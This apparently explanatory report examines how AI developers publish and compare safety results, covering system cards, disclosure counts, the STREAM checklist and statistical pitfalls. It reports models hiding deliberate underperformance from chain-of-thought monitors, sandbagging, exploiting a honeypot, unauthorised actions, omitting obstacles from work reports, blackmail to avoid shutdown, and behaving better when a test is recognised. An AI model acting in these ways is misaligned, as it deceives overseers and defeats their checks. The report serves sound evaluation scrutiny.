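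|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 2% | 50% | 90% |
| Model B | 20% | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| Usage-weighted mean | 10.5% | 4.3% | | |

The company could truthfully announce that its failure rate had fallen by more than half. Its customers would see fewer failures, because most of them had left model B. But neither model is safer, and anyone who still uses B is worse off. The company can avoid giving a false impression by using the same shares of use for both averages. The average then rises from 10.5% to 13.5% with the original 50–50 split, and from 2.9% to 4.3% with the later split.

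Published comparisons have a similar weakness when the model behind a company's name changes. A late-2025 table from the Future of Life Institute gives HELM AIR scores for one model from each of eight companies. The scores for summer 2026 look very different:

| Company | Late 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.40 (Grok 4) | 0.77 (Grok 4.3) |
| Z.ai | 0.55 (GLM-4.5-Air) | 0.94 (GLM 5.1) |
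| Anthropic | 0.90 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0.86 (Claude Opus 4.7) |

Part of Z.ai's rise could come from comparing a small model with a large one, since GLM-4.5-Air was a lightweight version of its generation, though Z.ai may also have improved its safety training a great deal. Anthropic's apparent decline may also reflect a change of model, because Sonnet and Opus are different product lines. When a table has one column for each company, readers can mistake a change of model for progress or decline.

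xAI's HELM AIR score nearly doubled while the institute's overall grade for the company fell from D to F. Both can be right, because the score measures refusals in a benchmark and the grade includes incidents and governance.

Many charts in the UK AI Security Institute's trends report plot the best result that any model had achieved by each date, so the line can't fall even if later models do worse. This suits dangerous capabilities, because the most capable model available determines what an attacker could do, but not safeguards, where the weakest model matters more. The institute notes that progress on safeguards can look rapid or slight depending on the systems and kinds of misuse measured.

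### Results without names

That report covers more than 30 models but, according to its appendix, does not label specific models or companies. It mentions OpenAI and Anthropic as developers of particular safety techniques, but does not link any test result to either. In a comparison of two systems, called Model A and Model B, the institute's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one and more than seven hours in the other, which was released six months later.

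The comparison shows that developers can make jailbreaks much harder to find, which is useful for policy. But a buyer can't use it to avoid Model A. The buyer also can't assume that the most capable models are well protected, because the institute found almost no relationship between capability and resistance to attack.

The institute had previously shared its results mainly with government and the companies, and it published the report because it thought the public needed to understand the pace of change. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) also describes the report as an accessible overview. If the institute had been required to include names, it might therefore not have published a report at all. It says it withheld details of its most sensitive tests to prevent misuse. Its only explanation for leaving out names is that it wanted to show trends, not compare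 developers. But naming a system that an expert can break in 10 minutes would have helped attackers choose a target. The institute has since named models in other work, including its tests of GPT-6 Astra.

FAR.AI, by contrast, named Grok and Gemini. It first sent its findings to the companies in confidence, and removed operational details from the public version. Whether naming the models did harm depends on how easily attackers could have found the weak ones themselves. FAR.AI suggests this would have been easy, since some of the successful jailbreaks used components that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes.

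The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated think tank, has run a comparable programme of model safety tests since 2024. *Abandoned?*, a 2025 issue of the ChinAI newsletter, reported that CAICT did not publicly attribute scores to companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a July 2025 round covering 15 models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

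A company that uses a Qwen model can't tell from those totals whether it has one of the two high-risk models. But the totals do show that at least five of Alibaba's nine Qwen models were at medium or high risk, because eleven of the 15 models were, and only six of the 15 came from the other two developers. When a group is this small, leaving out the names protects developers less than they might expect.

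CAICT also reported that harmful output from a Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% under attack. It gave no starting rate, just as OpenAI gave none for GPT-4's 82% reduction. Because CAICT also didn't name the model, nobody outside CAICT can use or check the result.

CAICT works with an industry alliance to persuade developers to take part, which ChinAI considers one reason CAICT has tested more regularly than other Chinese groups. Companies might be less willing to volunteer if CAICT published every bad score under their names. CAICT planned to issue certificates and publicise results from its 2026 round, but if only successful companies display their certificates, the companies that failed would be as hard to identify as before.

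### Fuel economy and crash tests

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration gives crash-test ratings to individual vehicle models, but its fuel-economy standards apply to the average of a manufacturer's fleet. A company can therefore sell an inefficient pickup truck if it also sells enough efficient cars.

Averaging works for fuel because consumption adds up. A gallon burned in a truck has the same effect on the climate as a gallon burned in a hatchback, so savings in one vehicle offset waste in another. Regulators use a harmonic mean for the fleet standard because it reflects the total fuel burned. If one car gets 20 miles per gallon and another gets 60, the ordinary mean is 40. But if each car drives 60 miles, together they burn four gallons to cover 120 miles, which is 30 miles per gallon, the same as the harmonic mean.

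The driver of a car with a two-star crash rating gets no protection from the five-star model that the same company sells to somebody else. An unsafe AI model is worse in one respect, because it can endanger people who never chose it. Attackers have good reason to look for the AI model with the weakest safeguards, whereas nobody looks for the least crashworthy car to hurt strangers with.

Some AI harms resemble fuel consumption in that the total matters. Made-up facts, mild flattery and clumsy refusals affect many ordinary users, and a usage-weighted mean is a sensible way to measure them. A government could use it to judge whether chatbots as a whole are becoming more reliable, without revealing to attackers which product is weakest. However, only the developers know how much people use each model, so outsiders would have to trust their weights. Even a common harm may also fall mostly on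 one group. If schools used the cheap Legacy model from the first example, the 3.05% average would understate the risk to their pupils.

None of the indexes and leaderboards described above proposes a fleet average for AI safety, which would let a developer offset a weak model with a strong one. Such an average would be reasonable for factual errors but dangerous for help with weapons. Even for fuel economy, US buyers don't have to rely on the manufacturer's average, because every new car has a label showing its own miles per gallon.

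## How many models have published results?

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, checked which models from nine large Chinese developers had a published safety result. The Indian Express reported that the firm found 857 releases between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a result tied to the specific model for 31 releases (3.6%), and only nine (1.1%) had one by launch day. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813. The other 13 presumably came with safety statements too general to qualify.

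The developers were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, so the 3.6% can't show that Chinese developers disclose less than American ones.

### What the 3.6% measures

The researchers collected 741 models made for products and 116 research models, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). They recorded each model's release date and licence, and whether the public could download its weights. They searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for results on harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. They did not count general statements that a developer had trained or tested a model for safety.

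SemiAnalysis accepted either a number or a substantive conclusion, so a developer could qualify with a sentence such as "the model gave no useful help with pathogens". Leaving out the research models would raise the share only to 4.2%, even if all 31 results belonged to product models.

The rule about families of models probably matters much more. SemiAnalysis didn't credit a flagship's result to its other sizes and versions. If each of the 31 models with results had four other versions without any, counting those too would raise the total to 155 releases, or 18%. The rule is strict, but it is right for anybody who wants to know about a particular model, because smaller versions often behave differently.

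The same rule makes the total depend on how companies name their models. A developer that gives every model size its own name has more releases to document than one that keeps updating a model under the same name. SemiAnalysis therefore warned against using its percentages to rank the companies by safety.

A single percentage covering almost six years also can't show whether practice is improving. It includes models from 2021 and 2022, before OpenAI published its GPT-4 system card, and it counts an obscure model the same as a chatbot with millions of users.

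A model without published results may still have been tested. The Chinese think tank CAICT tested 15 models in the 2025 round that ChinAI described, but didn't publish a score for any of them by name. Some models also have public results that their developers didn't publish. For example, the Future of Life Institute printed benchmark scores for Z.AI's GLM 5.1. SemiAnalysis searched the kinds of document that developers write, so its count is best read as a measure of what developers disclose, not of all public results.

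SemiAnalysis also reported that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests spanning hacking, biology and loss of control. At least one American flagship has published tests in all three areas. This measure is easier to compare across countries than the 3.6%, because it depends only on whether any flagship qualifies, not on the number of releases. However, a developer that covered only two of the three areas would still not qualify.

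### What OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it announced the release. The card covers all three of those areas, along with harmful requests, users under 18, false answers, health advice, and attacks hidden in web pages or documents that an agent reads.

OpenAI included hacking results from Irregular, an outside security company. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not defeat any fully hardened target. In OpenAI's own test of whether a model can break out of the software meant to contain it, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets and Sol against one.

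For biology, OpenAI set a numerical threshold for each of four tests of "Critical" capability, the level at which a model might help an expert develop a new pathogen. Astra stayed below all four. It came closest on a test of predicting how well a virus shell assembles, with a correlation of 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. Readers can therefore see how close Astra came, which they couldn't if OpenAI had reported only that it was below the thresholds.

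OpenAI published both favourable and unfavourable evidence on loss of control. Astra overstepped its instructions less often than Sol, but it was better at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI monitors for signs of misbehaviour. When OpenAI told Astra to hide deliberate underperformance, it could do so without the monitors noticing.

Some results show a trade-off that a single number would conceal. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on:

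| SecureBio's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Answered harmless requests | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra is more cautious in both directions. A biosecurity official would probably welcome the change, and a biology teacher might not.

Elsewhere, OpenAI gave only conclusions. Four private companies looked for ways around Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI didn't name the companies in that passage or say how many lesser jailbreaks they found. Its own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits. OpenAI said it had put mitigations in place, but didn't say how many jailbreaks it found or how often they worked after the fixes. It keeps a fuller Safeguards Report private because some of the details could help attackers. That is a reasonable argument for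 withholding attack methods, but the number of jailbreaks seems unlikely to help attackers.

### The cheaper models

On 22 September OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and added an appendix about them to Astra's card. In one test, OpenAI used other AI models to write prompts designed to get past refusals and recorded how often each model still refused. It ran the test without the extra filters that protect the public products.

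| Subject of the attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Hacking | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

Astra failed 2.7% of the time on the high-risk biology prompts, while Luna failed 26.2% of the time, almost ten times as often. If OpenAI had published only Astra's result, readers who assumed it applied to the whole family would have been badly wrong about Luna. This is good evidence for SemiAnalysis's rule.

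Cheaper models don't always score worse, so readers also can't use price to guess the missing numbers. Luna resisted hacking prompts better than the more expensive Sol, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two don't overlap. OpenAI cautioned that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too.

Another test placed each model where it could discover a message board used by what appeared to be other AI agents. Among the runs in which the model found the board, Sol took a specified unauthorised action in 11%, while Astra and Luna never did. The middle model did worst. (Luna found the board less often than the others, in 76% of runs.)

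Cheaper models can also be capable enough to matter. OpenAI treats both Sol and Luna as "High" in biology and chemistry, one level below Critical. Luna, the cheapest, exceeded the High threshold on two of the four tests that OpenAI reported:

| Test | High threshold | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| Open-ended questions about laboratory protocols | 54% | 44.4% | 34.9% |
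| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| General laboratory troubleshooting | 36.4% | 45.3% | 38.6% |

On the virology test Luna was almost level with Sol. A rule that required results only for flagships would miss this.

OpenAI did test Luna less thoroughly. It skipped the Critical biology tests because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High test, and GPT-5.6 Sol had stayed below the Critical thresholds. That inference is sound if the High tests measure the relevant skills. OpenAI also left Luna out of the tests of how well a model can control its chain of thought. Its only explanation was that previous cards had done the same, which doesn't justify the omission. It referred readers to the GPT-5.6 card for the safeguards on both models.

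### One model, several documents

Counting documents is a poor way to count models with published results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card covers three models: the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra, and Luna, the cheapest. A single model can also have several documents. GPT-6 Luna had an appendix in September, an update card shared with Sol on 7 October, and its own addendum dated 29 October. A customer who wants to know about GPT-6 Luna has to find all three and work out which results still apply.

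OpenAI's October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), is still an improvement on how the company handled the GPT-4o update in April 2025. OpenAI published a new card for an update to the two cheaper models, with sections on jailbreaks, health, false answers and deception.

Addenda can be hard to find. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, is about a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra. It has sections on most of the subjects in the Astra card, including jailbreaks and obedience to restrictions, but someone looking for Terra's results might not think to search under Astra.

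OpenAI collects these documents on a website, the Deployment Safety Hub. In late 2026, the updates on its home page, *Deployment safety*, included cards or addenda for an image generator, a hacking model called GPT-6 Cyber, and a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. A count of only chatbots would miss most of these. Including them would require different standards for each kind of product, since a test of whether a model gives help with nerve agents makes little sense for an image classifier.

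OpenAI's system cards describe a model at launch, while its separate Safety Evaluations Hub lets the company share results on an ongoing basis, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. The hub covers how often models make up facts or produce harmful content, and how often attempts to get around their rules succeed. OpenAI launched it after critics accused the company of not taking safety seriously. Ongoing updates are a good idea because models and tests both change after launch. But the hub's results come from evaluations that also appear in system cards, and OpenAI described them as only one part of how it decides whether a model is safe to release.

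The cards also change. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores because it had set up the original tests wrongly. Anyone who copied the scores on launch day had incorrect figures and would not know without checking the change log. Earlier that month OpenAI had rewritten its account of how often Astra reasons about how it will be graded, and removed a chart that compared models.

A new model's card can even contain worse news about older models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts in the jailbreak test above, according to the card for its successors. The figure is low partly because OpenAI chose prompts meant to defeat earlier models. OpenAI also gave models difficult hacking problems along with a honeypot, a tempting shortcut that they were not supposed to exploit. Without the production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit it in 59.6% of cases,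 while none of the three GPT-6 models tried. This result is harder to explain by the test's design. A company still using GPT-5.6 Sol would want to know about it, but has little reason to read the card for a model it hasn't bought.

OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different cards because it changes its tests, graders and policies over time, as well as the versions of older models it uses for comparison. A model's launch result can therefore differ from its result in a later card even if neither contains a mistake.

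The next flagship card, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), appeared on 17 November and covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the release of GPT-6.2 Astra the same day. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards at length in his newsletter thezvi, quotes OpenAI's ratings. OpenAI judged both models Critical for hacking and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra High for AI self-improvement, so a single self-improvement rating for "GPT-6.2" would have been wrong for one of them.

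The company again published unfavourable findings. It reported that resistance to jailbreaks had declined in testing, which led it to adjust when the models refuse high-risk requests. Both models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. That finding probably comes from the test described in the GPT-6.2 card's "Blocker Deception" section. The October card also has this section, but the September results for Sol and Luna don't, so OpenAI probably found the fault with a test it had added to its cards only weeks earlier.

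GPT-6.1 Astra is missing from this sequence because OpenAI held it back. According to Bloomberg, the company said the model wasn't as good as OpenAI wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done. A count of releases leaves out models like this. That makes sense for customers, who can't use them, but the tests that lead a developer to hold back a model may be among the most informative it runs.

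### Google's short card and long report

Google published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety and security report for Gemini 4 Argon, its newest flagship. In his review of both, thezvi approved of this split. It does suit two kinds of reader, but those who read only the card will miss a lot. For example, the card states that the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, "satisfied required launch thresholds", but it doesn't give the thresholds.

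The long report covers weapons, hacking, manipulation, the automation of AI research, and misalignment. Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the company's thresholds for serious help with cyberattacks, dangerous biological information, and the ability to evade human oversight. "Cannot rule out" is weaker than a finding that the model has these abilities, and a headline writer could easily confuse the two. It is still a substantive conclusion about a named model, so it would count under SemiAnalysis's rule.

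Google also added two assessments, one of how far it has automated its own AI research and one of the risk that people lose control of its models. It said it expanded its reporting because capabilities were advancing quickly and the public deserved more transparency.

Despite the document's length, thezvi complained that he often could not tell what the scores meant. He also noticed that Google compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, apparently choosing whichever made Argon look better, most clearly on flattery of users. He praised other results, including Argon's resistance to malicious instructions hidden in outside content. Google described the safeguards vaguely, which thezvi attributed to trade secrets.

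The documents differ in what they cover and in how much a reader can learn from them:

| Document | Models | Subjects | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card | Astra, later also Sol and Luna | Everyday harms, jailbreaks, deception, biology, hacking, self-improvement, evading monitors | Mostly figures, but only conclusions for some jailbreak testing |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Harmful requests, weapons, hacking, autonomy, misbehaviour | Mostly figures, but Fable's hacking ability is an inference from an older model |
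| Google's Argon model card | Argon | Everyday harms, with a summary of severe risks | Scores for everyday harms, conclusions for red-teaming and severe risks |
| Google's Argon safety report | Argon | Everyday harms, weapons, hacking, manipulation, automated research, misalignment | Figures and conclusions, some hard to interpret |
| DeepSeek's general account of its training | No specific model | Safety testing, data filtering, false answers | None |

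### What DeepSeek disclosed

The document in the last row is the kind that SemiAnalysis excluded. According to Arab 48, DeepSeek states that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, has internal systems for managing risk, and uses automatic filters and human reviewers to deal with problems in its training data. It also admits that it can't guarantee that its models won't produce false information. Even if all of this is true, it doesn't help a customer choose between two DeepSeek models.

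DeepSeek has published at least one specific result elsewhere. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that, according to a figure in DeepSeek's technical papers, its model's jailbreak rate is up to three times that of equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek said that a "risk control system" had solved the problem. Staff at the China Media Project then tried the chatbot on DeepSeek's own website, where that system was presumably running, and easily obtained instructions for making drugs, poisons and explosives. This informal trial shows that the safeguard could fail, but not how often.

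The worse figure is probably the relevant one for people who download DeepSeek's open-weight models and run them without that system. It would be a pity if publishing that figure mainly made DeepSeek look worse than competitors that published nothing. SemiAnalysis at least counts disclosures whether the results are good or bad.

### Surveys that look only at flagships

The Foundation Model Transparency Index takes nearly the opposite approach to SemiAnalysis. Stanford CRFM (2025), a university centre that studies large general-purpose models, examined 13 companies and one flagship model from each for the December 2025 edition. The index covers transparency in general, and safety results are only part of it.

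Seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted their own reports. The Stanford team wrote the reports for the other six: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. A company that fills in its own report can supply information that it never put in a model card, whereas outside researchers depend on what they can find. Some of the difference between the two groups in the index may therefore reflect companies' willingness to answer Stanford's questions rather than what an ordinary customer could have read beforehand.

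Choosing one flagship model per company was also difficult. The entries for Anthropic, Alibaba and Meta are "Claude 4", "Qwen 3" and "Llama 4", which are model families rather than single models. For xAI, the index used Grok 3, while the Future of Life Institute's safety scores from late 2025 were for Grok 4. Two surveys from the same season can have different results for a company because they covered different models.

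The index and SemiAnalysis's count both cover Alibaba and DeepSeek, and they could easily give opposite impressions of the same conduct. Suppose a developer publishes thorough results for its flagship and nothing for nine cheaper versions, and the flagship accounts for 80% of use. A survey of flagships would find full disclosure, SemiAnalysis's method would give 10%, and a figure weighted by use would be 80%. The weighted figure reflects a typical user's experience, but it doesn't help a school that has bought one of the nine cheaper versions.

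None of these methods is right for every purpose, but a fair comparison between countries has to use the same one for both. The result also depends on which models are counted. Six recent OpenAI models (GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol) all appear to qualify under SemiAnalysis's rule, at least five of them on launch day, but they come from one company that by then routinely published system cards. A full American count from 2021 would also have to include GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released without a system card, and the two smaller sizes of Llama 3.1, which Meta left out of its one sentence on weapons testing. The American share would almost certainly be well below 100% and probably above 3.6%, but the gap between the two countries can't be stated until somebody has counted both.

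## Can outsiders check and compare published results?

Outsiders can sometimes check a published safety result, but can rarely compare one developer's figures with another's. To check a result, they need to know what the testers measured and why the developer thinks the score supports its conclusion.

Even an accurate score can support a narrower claim than it seems to. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, points out that naming the capital of Laos from memory is harder than picking it from a list of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Both questions test geography, but they give different evidence of what somebody knows. Similarly, a model that can find errors planted in a published laboratory protocol can't necessarily help a user work out why an experiment failed.

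### The STREAM checklist

STREAM is a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) summarises it as 28 items in six groups. At most 23 apply to any one test, because some depend on whether the grader is human or automatic, or on whether the test includes a human comparison.

| Group | What the developer should report | What a reader can then judge |
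|---|---|---|
| Threat | The dangerous ability, the score that would establish it or rule it out, and a sample question | Whether the test has anything to do with the danger |
| Test and grading | The number and type of questions, the marking rules, and how well graders agreed | Whether another grader would have given the same score |
| Elicitation | The exact version, the safeguards switched on, and how testers prompted the model | Whether a more determined tester would have got more out of it |
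| Performance | Averages or maximums, margins of error, and the number of runs | Whether a difference could be luck |
| Baseline | How people did on the same test, or another useful comparison | Whether 40% is alarming or feeble |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, and any serious disagreement | Whether the conclusion follows from the results |

STREAM lets a developer withhold a sensitive detail and still meet the relevant reporting item if an independent party vouches for that detail.

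### Three reports from 2025

Reed and two colleagues, who had all helped write STREAM, applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly for being among the most detailed available in spring 2025. For most tests, two of the researchers independently rated each item as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. All three then settled disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and invited the companies to object.

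Of the 23 items, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met. No single test met nearly as many. Counting partial credit, the best-documented tests met 11 of 20 applicable items for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini. The companies also had different strengths. On a virology test that all three used, Google gave labelled margins of error but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

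The missing human scores made a large difference. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. (On the virology test, the experts had taken a harder version than Gemini had.)

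The version of a test can matter as much. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, in which each model picked one correct answer from a list. When SecureBio, which created the test, later made the models identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version had probably hidden a real gain in ability, and a reader of OpenAI's report alone would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1. SecureBio published its recommended method only after that report, so OpenAI had not ignored it.

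All three reports lacked seven of the items, including a sample question, a full account of elicitation, and a concrete statement of which results would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic, for example, described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing any of them, so a reader can't tell whether they tested recall or planning. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the pathogen's name removed, as OpenAI did in an earlier study. This would reveal much less to attackers, or to developers training the next model, than publishing the whole set.

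### The same questions in 2026

OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra gives readers a better idea of what would have changed its conclusion, because it includes the thresholds for the four Critical biology tests. It is less clear how the four results are combined into a rating. GPT-6 Luna was rated High despite scoring below two of the High thresholds, which suggests that a model doesn't need to exceed them all, but doesn't show whether exceeding one Critical threshold would be enough for a Critical rating.

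Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 includes an exercise where people worked on difficult biology problems with the model's help. The first version of STREAM covers only fixed sets of questions, but most of its criteria are relevant here too. The answers below come from the passages thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

| Question | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|
| What was the task? | One scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and one about rare earths, with 16 participants answering for each |
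| How well did people do? | No submission so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility |
| What is the baseline? | Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5 |
| What did participants think? | 13 of 16 in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model |
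| What were the model's weaknesses? | It overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered |

This is informative, and Anthropic included evidence on both sides. But the two baselines are opinions about what people could have done unaided, which are weaker evidence than results from a group that attempted the task unaided. thezvi agreed that the model had not crossed Anthropic's next biological threshold but wanted to know what higher number would have crossed it. Without that number, a reader may accept the conclusion but be unable to tell how close the model came.

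Sometimes the published tests contribute little to the conclusion. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because the model had already done too well on most of the relevant tests for them to be useful. Surveying people who work with a model is reasonable, but outsiders can't easily question them about their answers.

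*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often score highly on dangerous-capability tests, and that the companies usually don't explain why those results indicate safety. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that the tests also don't strongly show that models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons, partly because they may miss the physical difficulties of the work. Epoch nevertheless thought Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its safeguards, since the tests did make the danger plausible.

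### Six failures and twelve failures

Suppose one model complies with 6 of 200 harmful requests (3%) and another with 12 of 200 (6%). A journalist could truthfully report that the second failed twice as often.

The margins of error are wide. The 95% interval for the first model runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%, which is roughly the range of true rates that six failures would make believable. For the second, it runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%. To test the difference, a statistician can combine the two samples, giving 18 failures in 400 requests, or p = 0.045, and calculate:

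z = (0.06 − 0.03) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.03 ÷ 0.0207 ≈ 1.45

By convention, a difference counts as significant if z is at least 1.96. If the two models were equally safe, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear by chance about 15% of the time. This doesn't show that they are equally safe, since 200 requests may be too few to reveal a real difference. If the true rates were 3% and 6%, testers would need about 750 requests for each model to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

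That calculation treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. If both models received the same 200 requests, it matters which ones they failed. Suppose the second model failed all six that the first failed, plus six more. The models would then differ on six requests, and the first would have done better on all of them. An exact test gives a probability of about 3% for a result that lopsided, which is significant. If the models failed on 18 different requests, the probability would be about 24%. The totals are the same in both cases, so a developer needs to publish more than totals, and answers to each request can show whether the difference is significant.

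All this assumes that both models were tested on the same requests. If each developer wrote its own 200, the 3% might come from plain questions and the 6% from skilled attacks, and the second model could easily be safer. A larger sample would make each rate more precise without making the two comparable.

Less visible choices also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that changing only the computing resources available during a coding test could shift scores by more than the gap between leading models. Those were capability tests, but safety tests of agents often use similar setups. A one-point lead in a table that combines two developers' figures is therefore very weak evidence of a real difference between the models.

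### Choosing which results to show

A developer can mislead readers with true figures by leaving out the unfavourable ones, and it has many tests to choose from. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which testers had used only 12 on leading models by March 2024. If a developer ran 20 independent tests on a new model that was exactly as safe as the old one, it would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one statistically significant "improvement". Readers would need to know about the other 19 tests to discount that result.

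A developer can also make a new model look better by choosing which older model to compare it with. Suppose a new model flatters users in 15% of conversations, while the previous large model did so in 10% and the previous small model in 20%. The developer could mention only the small model and report that flattery fell by a quarter, even though it rose by half compared with the large model.

An example is thezvi's complaint about Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon. In his summary, Argon is better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at refusing to create forbidden content, but another claim of improvement compares Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google could reasonably say that Flash was its more recent model and Pro was closer to Argon in purpose. But if the comparison model changes from test to test and Argon always wins, readers are right to be suspicious. Google could remove the doubt by printing both older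 models' scores beside every Argon score.

Developers also choose which capability results to publish. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi complains that OpenAI picked launch charts for GPT-6.2 that made its models look cheap for their ability. One chart included Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting, apparently only to show a high cost.

Testers can also select alarming results. In 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that Claude Opus 4 had threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, most coverage failed to emphasise that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had tried repeatedly. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, said he had closed off the model's other options one at a time, and defended a deliberately shocking demonstration as a way to teach people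 about the risk. That is a fair purpose, but such a demonstration can't measure how often a model would blackmail a real user. The UK AI Security Institute criticised many studies of this kind for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions.

Readers should also check whether a developer corrects mistakes that had helped it. According to the change log in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, the company lowered one capability score from 53.1% to 53.0% after better software caught three more cases of cheating. The change is trivial, but readers can see that Anthropic made it and why.

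### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested. If the model behaves better as a result, its published score will be better than its behaviour in ordinary use would justify.

Suppose a model fails 1% of the time when it recognises a test and 11% when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the measured failure rate is:

(0.8 × 1%) + (0.2 × 11%) = 3%

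In ordinary use, where the model seldom identifies a prompt as a test, the rate would be close to 11%. Suppose the next model behaves exactly the same way but identifies 90% of the tests. Its measured rate would fall to 2%, and the developer could honestly report an improvement even though customers are no safer. The margin of error wouldn't reveal the problem, because running more tests that the model can identify would only make the misleading figure more precise.

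Awareness of being tested may affect dangerous-capability tests differently. A model could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, and so appear less dangerous than it is. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes two motives that Anthropic considered: a model might want to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it will face. Somebody could also instruct a model to underperform. Awareness can also make behaviour look worse, if a model attacks a target because it has correctly guessed that the target isn't real.

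Developers now report some measurements of whether models can tell they are being tested. In its 2026 card for GPT-6.2, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Thezvi inferred that future versions would always detect when they were being tested unless OpenAI changed course, which goes further than the evidence. He also noted that GPT-6 Astra could be aware of a test without mentioning it, so counting the times a model writes "this looks like a test" will underestimate how often it is aware of one.

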